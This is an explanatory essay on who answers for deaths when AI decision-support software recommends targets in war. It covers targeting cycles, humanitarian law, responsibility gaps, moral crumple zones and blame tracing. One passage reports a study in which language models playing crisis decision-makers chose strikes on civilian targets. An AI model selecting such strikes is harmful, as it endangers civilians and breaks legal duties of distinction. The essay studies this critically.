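# Individual Responsibility and Accountability When Algorithms Advise on Attacks in War

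## What do these systems do in combat, and what does it mean to answer for their use?

Armed forces have used computers to plan attacks for decades, at first for calculations such as how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. Over the past ten years, software has become more closely involved in decisions about whom to kill. It now searches drone video and satellite images for vehicles and people, uses phone data to estimate who belongs to an enemy force, and proposes what to strike first and with which weapon. A person usually still makes the decision. If that decision is a mistake and civilians die, philosophers, lawyers and officers disagree about who should answer for it. Some hold that the person who approved the strike is as responsible as they would be without the software. Others doubt that someone with two minutes to review a screen full of machine-generated labels makes the kind of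 decision that blame requires.

### Labels, predictions and recommendations

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes outputs that describe what is there, predict what is likely, or prescribe an action. One system may produce all three.

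Suppose a drone is filming a man who walks towards a farmhouse with something long on his shoulder. A descriptive output is a box labelled "rifle" around the object. A predictive output is a 0.87 probability that he is a fighter, based on where his phone has been and which other phones it has called. A prescriptive output puts him fourth on a list of targets and suggests a small guided missile from the drone.

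A label is the easiest output to check, because an analyst can look at the picture and see whether the object is a rifle. An analyst can't check a score of 0.87 for whether a man is a fighter just by looking at him. The score depends on which past cases the developers counted as fighters, and on the assumption that his phone calls mean the same thing theirs did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behavior, which lack accurate models. A ranking adds a judgment about which targets matter most, and a commander who would disagree with that judgment may never learn that the ranking includes it.

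Older systems were easier to question because they followed rules that programmers had written. The same input always gave the same output, and an officer could in principle redo the calculation (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Software based on machine learning derives its own rules from examples. In an illustration from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the software labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labeled "missile" in the training data.

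None of these outputs settles whether anyone may attack the man. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 conference session at which Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, made this point. Detecting a weapon does not establish that its carrier may lawfully be attacked, since policemen and some farmers also carry rifles. Whether an attack is lawful at that moment depends on how the person behaves and who else is nearby.

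### How an autonomous weapon differs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it fires unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk from autonomous weapons direct and the risk from decision support indirect. They also note that autonomous weapons operate during the attack itself, while decision support can shape the choice of targets weeks earlier, when officers are drawing up lists, and can help them assess the damage afterwards.

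The difference between a system that advises and one that acts alone can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. Habit can also blur the difference, because an operator who approves every recommendation as it appears is formally a decision-maker but adds very little to the process. International talks have nonetheless concentrated on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this has drawn attention away from uses of AI that may have more influence on how armies fight.

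### Who does what in an attack

Targeting starts long before anyone fires. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes a cycle of about six phases. The following steps simplify that cycle for a planned attack on a military compound.

1. The commander states what the attacks should achieve, within limits that the government sets.
2. Intelligence analysts collect evidence about the compound from images, intercepted signals and other sources. Targeting officers, whose job is to match targets to military aims, add it to the target list or find it on the no-strike list and drop it.
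3. Targeting officers work out which weapon would have the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. A legal adviser gives an opinion, and the commander decides.
5. An operator, who may be a pilot, a drone crew or a gun crew, carries out the attack.
6. Analysts study the result, and their findings feed the next round.

Legal advisers play a smaller part than outsiders tend to assume. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account from the US military's European Command, describes their job roughly as making recommendations; they "do not approve or disapprove." The commander makes the final decision. Tollast and colleagues treat delegation, meaning who may take which decisions, as one of the central ideas in targeting. Fairly junior officers can approve many attacks, but ministers keep the most sensitive ones for themselves.

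The operator's role is often larger than it looks. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) describes a crewed F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound. Staff have planned the strike in advance, but the compound and its surroundings keep changing. A bus, for example, may have parked at the gate since the last photograph. A second, faster cycle therefore runs within the planning cycle: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing the means, engaging and assessing.

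Software can be used at nearly every step. It can label images in the second, suggest weapons in the third, track the target in the fifth and compare photographs in the sixth. A human commander still makes the decision in the fourth step, but by then software has already processed much of what the commander sees.

All this describes *deliberate targeting*, in which staff identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead. *Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that turn up during operations, such as the man at the farmhouse. The same questions apply, but there may be only minutes to answer them. An officer with delegated authority may have to decide with the analyst and the lawyer on the same call, before the man goes indoors. The ICRC's study cites estimates that software could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

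The volume of targets adds to the pressure. Tollast and colleagues contrast counter-terrorism campaigns, with a planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic attacks a day, with large wars, in which there may be hundreds of targets a day. Fewer people may handle them, too. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 a US Army corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Cutting staff this much also removes many of the people who might have noticed an error before it reached the commander. The ICRC's study warns that if one system merges enough steps, the human role may shrink to "either approving or negating a proposed plan".

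### Systems in use

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It labels possible targets in live video, ranks the aircraft or other means available to strike them, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Tollast and colleagues group Ukraine's Avengers platform with these systems because it combines scattered data and targeting tasks in one piece of software.

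Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track thousands of potential targets ahead of a conflict. Press accounts of the war in Gaza that began in 2023 describe three tools with narrower uses. Gospel reportedly recommended buildings to strike. Lavender reportedly scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a person already on the target list reached a given place.

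### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not forbid commanders to take advice from software, but it puts duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, identifies three points at which they depend on intelligence to meet these duties: deciding whether the target is a military objective, weighing the harm to civilians, and taking effective precautions.

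**Distinction** requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses this protection for as long as he does so. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that he is. The label "rifle" and the 0.87 are therefore evidence about the man at the farmhouse, but neither amounts to a finding that he is a lawful target.

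**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Because the rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, an attack can breach it without killing any civilians, and can comply with it despite killing many if nobody could reasonably have foreseen their presence. In Tollast and colleagues' account of how armies apply the rule, staff must quantify and reduce the risk to civilians, and then someone with the authority to do so must accept the remaining risk.

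The principle of **precautions** requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, a duty that *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* traces to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or reduce harm to civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or watching the target for another hour. How much they must verify depends on what is feasible, and a staff with three weeks can verify more than one with three minutes.

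The humans who use a system must comply with the law, not the system itself, as the ICRC put it in a submission to the United Nations. The ICRC adds, in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, that a commander who judges a target solely on one system's output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess the information available from all sources.

### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose the commander approves the attack on the man at the farmhouse, and the missile kills him and his two sons. The long object turns out to have been an irrigation pipe. Asking who was responsible means asking at least five questions, and the answer may not be the same person each time.

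*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. A technician who kept a drone's satellite link running is causally responsible for a strike that could not have happened without the link, but nobody would blame her for it.

*Responsibility by role* consists of the duties that come with a post. A new officer takes over the unit the next day. He was on leave abroad when the missile hit and had no part in the deaths, but it is now his job to preserve the video and find out what went wrong.

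A person has *moral responsibility* for an act or outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. For example, an analyst from another team might walk past the screen, see water dripping from the end of the "rifle" and keep quiet because she dislikes arguments. The missile is a second from the house and nobody can divert it, so her silence does not cause the deaths. Watching that screen is not her job, and no court would convict her of killing anyone. She still deserves some blame for keeping quiet, but not for the deaths.

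*Legal liability* means being subject to a legal sanction or a duty to pay. If a statute requires the defence ministry to compensate, without proof of fault, the families of civilians whom its forces kill by mistake, the ministry owes the money even if everyone involved did nothing wrong.

*Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The commander who approved the strike has to appear before a board of inquiry that can end her career. Suppose the board clears her because she shows that she had the video checked, that an informant's report agreed with it and that she had good reason not to wait. She has still been fully accountable for the strike, though she was not to blame for it. If she had noticed the dripping pipe and approved the strike anyway, in an army that never holds inquiries, she would have been to blame but not accountable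 to anyone.

The ICRC holds that responsibility and accountability for legal judgements rest with individuals and their commanders and "cannot be transferred to a machine", and similar statements recur in official documents. On the definitions above, this is plainly right, since a program cannot appear before a board or go to prison. But it does not follow that a human must be to blame whenever the machine is not. A commander who has the duty to decide is responsible by role. Whether she is also morally responsible for the farmer's death depends on what she could have done and known.

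### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have described these requirements as two conditions. One, the *control condition*, is that a responsible person could have acted otherwise, or acted from their own judgement. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these blame requires. Some think the person must have had a real alternative, while others think it is enough that they acted for their own reasons, even if no alternative was open. Those who hold the first view would ask whether a commander could have refused the recommendation, and those who hold the second would ask whether she weighed it at all before approving it.

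The *knowledge condition* says that a person is responsible only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it risked. The commander did not know that the supposed rifle was a pipe, but that excuses her only if she could not reasonably have been expected to find out. If the system's tests had shown that it often mistakes pipes for rifles, and she had never asked about its errors although asking was part of her job, she is to blame for her ignorance. If no test had revealed this kind of error and no one could have spotted it on the video, she has a good excuse.

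Both conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and blame varies with them. They can also fail for everyone involved, including the commander, the operator and the engineers who trained the software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

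## Why might the person who decides not be responsible for the result?

Two papers shaped the debate about responsibility gaps. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and discussed mostly lifts, medical software and a robot dog. Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. Both papers concern machines that act without a human decision, so neither argument applies unchanged to an officer who approves each attack.

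### The original argument

Matthias starts from ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The instructions, written or merely understood, pass control of a product from the maker to the user, and responsibility passes with it. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

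1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they are in use, in response to what they encounter there.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine does in a particular case.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody meets the conditions, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

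One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the question of who is responsible for this failure remains unsettled, even if the manufacturer can prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run.

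Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that would justify the act. Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use, namely that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody accepts responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

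Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they do not control a machine that makes its own choices. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but have too little moral understanding to deserve punishment.

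An army could declare the commander responsible. Sparrow thinks this is fair for long-range artillery, because an officer who fires it accepts the risk that some shells will miss. He thinks it becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the army would be punishing the officer for something he could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

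### What changes when a human approves the attack

The ICRC gives an example of an output that shows 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. Suppose a major receives this output and approves the strike. The vehicle turns out to be an excavator, and the shells kill its driver and two neighbours who were helping him clear rubble.

Much of Sparrow's argument still applies. Someone ought to answer to the families, and the software cannot. If its makers told the army that it sometimes confuses excavators with tanks, they can say that the army accepted the risk. But Sparrow's argument assumes that no human chose the target, and here the major did. Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expected armies to drop the requirement as combat became faster.

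Sparrow also saw that approving an attack might not be enough to make a person responsible for it. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and displays each object as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the icon. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong, but he leaves the question open.

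Matthias's point about machines that keep learning applies to only some targeting software, since engineers can train a model, freeze it and measure its errors before anyone uses it. His remarks about supervision apply more widely. He gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, and points out that nobody would need the software if an expert were there to check every diagnosis. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast to follow. Armies buy targeting software largely because their analysts cannot watch all the video, so a major who approves its recommendations cannot redo its work.

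In another of Matthias's cases, a technician on Earth gives every command to a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The technician steers the vehicle through a sandstorm, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss. If he is right, a human decision is not enough to prevent a responsibility gap, because the person must also be able to see what is happening and respond to it.

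For attacks that a human approves, the argument needs a new premise that the approval fails the control condition or the knowledge condition. Nobody can establish this for decision-support systems in general, because whether it is true may vary from one strike to the next, even when the same officer uses the same software.

### How advice can weaken control

The major could have rejected the recommendation, but how realistic that option was depends on how her headquarters works. In *Transcending weapon systems*, a 2024 article on the ethics of decision support, Klaus describes "acceleration pressure", where staff who slow down to check an output may face peer pressure or even bullying once software has made fast decisions normal. Suppose the major gets 40 recommendations in a shift, has two minutes for each, and must justify every rejection to her superior but no approvals. She could still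 reject any single recommendation, but she couldn't check all 40 properly.

So she has a real, if uncomfortable, alternative to approving each strike, but two minutes may not be long enough for her to form her own judgement.

The problem can continue down the chain of command. Klaus fears that soldiers who receive detailed orders on a display, including routes and targets, will carry them out without checking, even when they can see something that the staff cannot. An observer near the excavator might have noticed its bucket but not mentioned it because he assumed that headquarters had better information.

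### How advice can weaken knowledge

A figure of 85% looks like a known error rate. Suppose it comes from a test in which the software labelled 85 of 100 tanks and 15 of 100 excavators as tanks. Of the 100 vehicles it labelled as tanks, 85 were tanks.

Now suppose that the major's town contains two tanks and 30 excavators, because its residents are rebuilding. If the software performs as well as it did in the test, it will on average label 1.7 tanks correctly and mislabel 4.5 excavators as tanks, so only about 27% of the vehicles it labels as tanks will be tanks. The major who reads "85%" is badly misinformed, and she can see nothing on her screen that would reveal the error.

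War makes such errors harder to predict. The ICRC warns that an enemy's deception can quickly make training data obsolete, and that machine learning can fail in ways that testers could not anticipate. Klaus notes that opaque software also makes mistakes harder to find, because staff cannot see why it proposes a course of action. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can add to the problem. But the ICRC is also concerned about conscientious users, who may be willing but unable to examine an output.

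Explanations could help. If the screen showed that the label was based on the vehicle's tracks and a long projecting shape, the major might realise that an excavator has both. In *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt discusses recruiters who use software to decide whom to interview. She argues that we can hold them accountable for their decision if they understand its moral significance and still follow the recommendation.

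Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, raises a problem that more time and better statistics would not solve. Decisions reflect value judgements, and decision support software can make it hard to tell whose judgements they are, even when it only describes what is there. The developers of Matthias's cancer software sensibly preferred false alarms to missed cancers, because a missed cancer can kill, but in targeting a false alarm can kill a civilian. If an engineer set the targeting software to miss as few tanks as possible, the major is applying the engineer's judgement about how many mistaken attacks that is worth, perhaps without knowing that anyone made such a judgement.

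One objection is that commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American defence institute, notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. Software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Those records would help a board of inquiry, but they would not help the major when she has to decide. She could have asked a scout how far away he was and whether he knew what an excavator looks like, but the software may not let her ask such questions. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report. That comparison is fair if she could have questioned the software but did not.

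### Four gaps in one strike

So far the question has been whether the major is to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of several kinds of responsibility that can be missing. They also argue that a large bureaucracy with simple software can produce these gaps, even without machines that learn, because so many people contribute to each decision. They distinguish four gaps, and the excavator strike could involve all of them.

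In a **culpability gap**, something goes badly wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The developers tested the software on every vehicle the army had listed. The officer who wrote the list left out excavators because no earlier system had confused them with tanks. The major relied on the test results, as she had been trained to do. This is the gap in moral responsibility that Matthias and Sparrow described.

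A gap in **moral accountability** arises when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. The driver's brother asks the major why she thought the excavator was a tank, and she can tell him only that the software labelled it as one. The gap would exist even if the brother did not want to blame anyone, and even if the vehicle had been a tank. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient.

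**Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from public officials. For example, a parliamentary committee might question a general, who refers it to the contractor, who replies that the model is a trade secret. As governments rely more on private software, some of their discretion moves to engineers and data analysts whose work is harder for the public to examine.

**Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. People may be unaware of the duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. In the paper's military example, personnel know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but have had too little training, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. If the major had a half-day course on how to operate the software and none on how it fails, this gap arose months before the strike.

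Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the contractor released its records, the general could give the committee a full explanation, but there might still be nobody to blame. Similarly, a court-martial could convict the major without the committee learning why the software classified the target as a tank.

Some philosophers doubt that a culpability gap is a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss two of them, Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would accept similar accidents with AI if the risk to each person were as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that the hard part is deciding which precautions are reasonable for AI, and that this is too much of a moral question to leave to engineers.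 The comparison is also weaker in war, because people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, while the excavator driver gained nothing from the army's software.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame someone for what they could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system rather than the person.

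One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought that too much water was flowing through the system and shut off pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. When the accident began, workers were trying to unclog a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators' actions helped cause the accident and made it worse, but she objects that the public account left out everything that had made those actions likely.

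The major could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the approval, while the list that omits excavators is attached to a contract that few people have read. Filler, who demands a great deal of commanders, warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance of a system and so push accountability down to their subordinates. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, uses the term "cooked" apples for good soldiers whose own institutions have put them in situations where they cannot decide well, in contrast to the "bad apples" whom armies like to blame for civilian deaths.

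Elish's problem and Sparrow's can occur in the same case. A court that blames the major for everything treats her unfairly and may also stop looking for the person who approved the list.

### Does starting the process make someone responsible?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, replies to Matthias and Sparrow that software does nothing until a human activates it. He imagines a fully automated car factory where a worker presses a button to start each production cycle. If the robots build the car as designed, the worker is responsible for the result. In a second scenario, a part is missing and the robots improvise a replacement, so the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio concedes that full responsibility "may be too much" for the worker if nobody could have foreseen this. He still denies that the robots are agents, because they only carry out a process that a human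 began.

Calderonio then applies the idea to Sparrow's commander. He thinks the commander had enough control and foresight to be blamed, because the commander could have chosen not to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

The argument is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because the major makes a new decision about each attack. It shows that her choice was a necessary cause of the deaths, but causal responsibility alone does not justify blame. Calderonio also needs to show foresight, and foreseeing that the software will sometimes be wrong is different from foreseeing that it is wrong about this vehicle. Foreseeing occasional errors makes the major answerable for taking a risk, as with artillery. But to know whether the risk was reasonable, she needs an error rate that holds in her town, and she does not have one.

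### A norm is not a finding

The ICRC holds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but it acknowledges in the same passage that decision-support systems may create difficulties for accountability, especially individual criminal responsibility. The two statements are compatible because the first is a norm, which can hold even when a particular person is not in fact in a position to meet it.

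A hospital's rule that surgeons must be sober does not show that tonight's surgeon is sober, and if she isn't, the hospital should stop the operation. Similarly, if the major cannot meet the conditions for responsibility, the norm gives her army a reason to enable her to meet them or to stop using the software for such attacks. It does not show that she is to blame for the deaths. The ICRC's recommendations fit this reading, since they call for users to be able to understand and challenge outputs, compare them with another source and have enough time to deliberate.

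Filler goes further, arguing that any accountability gap is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than inherent in the technology. Commanders can delegate the execution of an attack but not the responsibility for it. As fighting gets faster, he says, responsibility moves "upstream" to the people who test the software, limit its use and authorise it. He compares them to a navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. In his view, leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision.

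This is a good reason to look beyond the major. Many of the facts that might excuse her, such as the two-minute limit and the missing excavators, were somebody's decision. But the captain's failure to train her crew is a different fault from steering the ship into another one, and her removal does not settle who was to blame for the steering. Saying that the institution chose badly also helps little if 40 officials each made a small part of the choice. Filler's claim is also too strong, because an institution can test carefully and still meet an error that nobody could have anticipated.

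### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child runs into the road. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*. A person who lacked control or knowledge at the time of the harm may still be to blame because of an earlier choice, made when they had enough of both. *Culpable ignorance* works the same way. According to Devitt, people who lack information are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from having it.

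Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to a commander with enough training and knowledge who consciously deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. She can be culpable even if nobody can explain what the system did, because she knew it was unpredictable when she chose to use it.

How much the major is to blame depends on what happened before the strike. If she read three months earlier that nobody had tested the software in towns, and asked for it anyway because a neighbouring brigade already had it, her ignorance about the excavator is largely her own fault. But if she took up her post on Monday, asked for the error rates and heard from her superior that they were secret, much of the blame moves to whoever kept them from her. Filler writes that "unexamined ignorance" of a system disqualifies the commander who authorises its use, but in this second case the major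 did try to examine it.

She is not fully excused, however. She is aware that she doesn't know how often the software is wrong, yet she keeps approving strikes. Ignorance is a weak excuse for someone who knows she is ignorant and risks other people's lives anyway. Lack of control is a better defence, but it succeeds only if she really had no way to delay the strikes or check the targets, and if someone less careful would have replaced her had she refused.

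Responsibility can also be traced to the people who choose the software. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These figures suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal, though they do not predict how many civilians would die if officers used the models for advice, because the models were playing the decision-maker rather than advising one. A procurement official who sees such results and buys the worse model because it is cheaper has chosen to put more civilians at risk.

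Blame is usually less specific for decisions made longer before an attack. The official has never heard of the excavator driver and is not to blame for his death in the way that someone who recognised the excavator and fired would be. The official is at fault for exposing many people to a needless risk, and that fault would be the same if by luck nobody had died.

Sometimes nobody is at fault. Suppose the official compared the models, the testers included construction vehicles, and the major checked what she could, but the software still failed in a way that nobody had seen before. Sparrow allows for such accidents, because he objects to a weapon only when it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. By that standard, an occasional death for which nobody is to blame does not rule out a decision-support system. The objection is much more serious if the system's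 users can rarely check what they approve and had no say in whether to use it.

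## Is accountability possible only in simple, unambiguous engagements?

How much blame the major deserves for the excavator strike depends largely on whether she could have checked the software's label. Some attacks are easy to check, and others are almost impossible. This suggests a general rule, that a person can answer for an attack on a machine's advice only if the situation is simple enough for them to judge it themselves. The argument for the rule goes like this:

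1. To answer for an attack, a person must be able to give their own grounds for believing that it was lawful.
2. If a system recommended the target, the person has such grounds only after an *independent check*, which tests the recommendation against evidence that does not come from the same system or the same data.
3. People can make this check when the scene is simple and they have enough time.
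4. They cannot make it when the target rests on patterns in data, when any civilians are out of sight, or when the decision takes seconds.
5. A person can therefore answer for an attack only in the simple kind of case.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to defend all five steps together, but several authors defend parts of it. An article in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft comes close to step 1 when it argues that the laws of war assume an attacker who can state the factual basis for believing the target was legitimate. Drinkall finds a related claim in the literature, that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from "accountable human deliberation". The ICRC supports step 2 when it calls for "sufficient independent scrutiny" of a system's recommendations. The study it commissioned supports part of step 4, since it finds that users have more trouble judging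 a system's limits as its tasks become harder to define mathematically. But the ICRC does not draw the conclusion in step 5. It wants armies to design and use the systems so that people can check them.

The conclusion concerns what the major could tell a board of inquiry, which can call her to account however little she knew. If she made no check, she can explain why she trusted the software but not why she thought this vehicle was a tank.

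### The nearest thing to a full statement

The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. She is formally in charge of every shot, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for any of them. He thinks a navy that held her liable for mistakes would be exploiting her.

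He then argues that a commander with plenty of time can be in a similar position. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators found unthinkable. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators credited the move with winning the game. A commander who receives a recommendation like this cannot test it against her own judgement, because it contradicts what she has learned. She knows only how reliable the system is in general, and other people were responsible for establishing that. Simpson concludes that responsibility moves to those who authorise the system and regulate its use.

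Simpson extends his argument beyond surprising advice. He claims that once an army has authorised a system, a commander who uses it as directed escapes blame even when it recommends what she would have chosen herself. This goes too far, because if the major can see from her window that the "tank" is a school bus, the army's authorisation does not excuse her for shelling it. Simpson's argument works when the commander has nothing to add to the recommendation, but in easy cases she has a great deal to add.

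Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. They argue that commanders can and should answer for AI systems under their control, even highly autonomous ones, as "digital subordinates". The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A commander whose soldiers commit crimes answers for how she supervised them, even if she did not see what they saw. Someone could likewise answer for how she supervised an AI system, even if she could not explain each target it proposed.

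### Five dimensions and five cases

An engagement can be simple in at least five respects: how much of the target the person can see, what makes the target lawful, whether civilians are present, how much time there is, and how much of the decision is a value judgement. An engagement may be simple in one respect and very difficult in another.

| Case | What the person can see | What would make the target lawful | Civilians | Time | Value judgement |
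|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in open desert | The tank | What it is | None nearby | Usually minutes or more | Little |
| Person holding a rifle or a camera | The person, perhaps not the object | What the person is doing | The person may be one | Seconds | Some |
| Man whose phone records match a pattern | Nothing that shows whether he is a fighter | His role in an armed group | He may be one | Often days | Some, in deciding who counts as a fighter |
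| House where a family may be present | Walls and a roof | Who or what is inside | Perhaps several, out of sight | Minutes to days | A great deal |
| Fixed site from a database | The whole site, if somebody looks | What it is used for now | Depends on the use | Often weeks | Little for a remote depot, more in a town |

The tank comes closest to a simple, unambiguous engagement. An officer can recognise its turret and tracks on ordinary video. The excavators that the major's software mislabelled are absent, so many fewer labels will be wrong. She must still look at more than the label, because the crew might be surrendering, but she has a fair chance of seeing that on the video. If the tank is an inflatable decoy, the strike wastes a missile but kills no one.

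A sharper picture may show whether the object is a rifle or a camera but still leave open whether it is permissible to shoot. In a shooting experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues told Australian cadets that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets had to look for hostile intent. The case is nearly as simple as the tank if someone aims at a patrol, but not if he walks past with a rifle on his shoulder, however clear the image.

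A camera cannot show that a man belongs to an armed group. A drone could spend a week filming the man with the suspicious phone records as he buys bread, visits his brother and repairs a motorcycle, but both fighters and civilians do these things. To check whether he is a member, analysts would need a different kind of evidence, such as a captured membership list or an intercepted order. They may have days to look for it, but it may not exist. They may also find a second report that seems to confirm the first, without realising that its author started from the same phone records.

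The house has almost the reverse problem. Suppose several good sources agree that a senior enemy officer lives there. The officer is a lawful target, but the commander needs to know who else is at home. Her staff can count people going in and out if they start watching the door early enough, but they will still miss a baby who has not left the house all week.

Fixed sites are a difficult case for step 4, which implies that nobody can check a recommendation that rests entirely on data. Khachatryan, in an article on the law of war, warns that a system trained on outdated or biased data may take a school for an ammunition depot. Because the building stays in place, an analyst can order a new photograph, notice the playground and compare the address with a list of schools. An officer who approves the strike without asking for any of these checks could have had her own grounds for the decision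 but made no effort to get them.

Step 4 therefore treats three different obstacles as if they were equally serious. Staff can often check data about a building's use by observing the building, but they can't easily check data about a man's loyalties. They can make up for poor visibility by taking more time, such as by watching the house for two days. Even the best-placed officer can lose her advantage if a superior wants an answer within a minute.

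### Human sources that nobody can verify

If a person's "own grounds" had to be things they had seen for themselves, few commanders could ever have answered for an attack. Suppose a colonel shells a barn because an informant reported a mortar there. She has never met the informant and cannot look inside the barn. Human judgement is opaque too, as Filler noted, so if she can answer for that attack, it is not obvious why she could not answer for one that software recommended.

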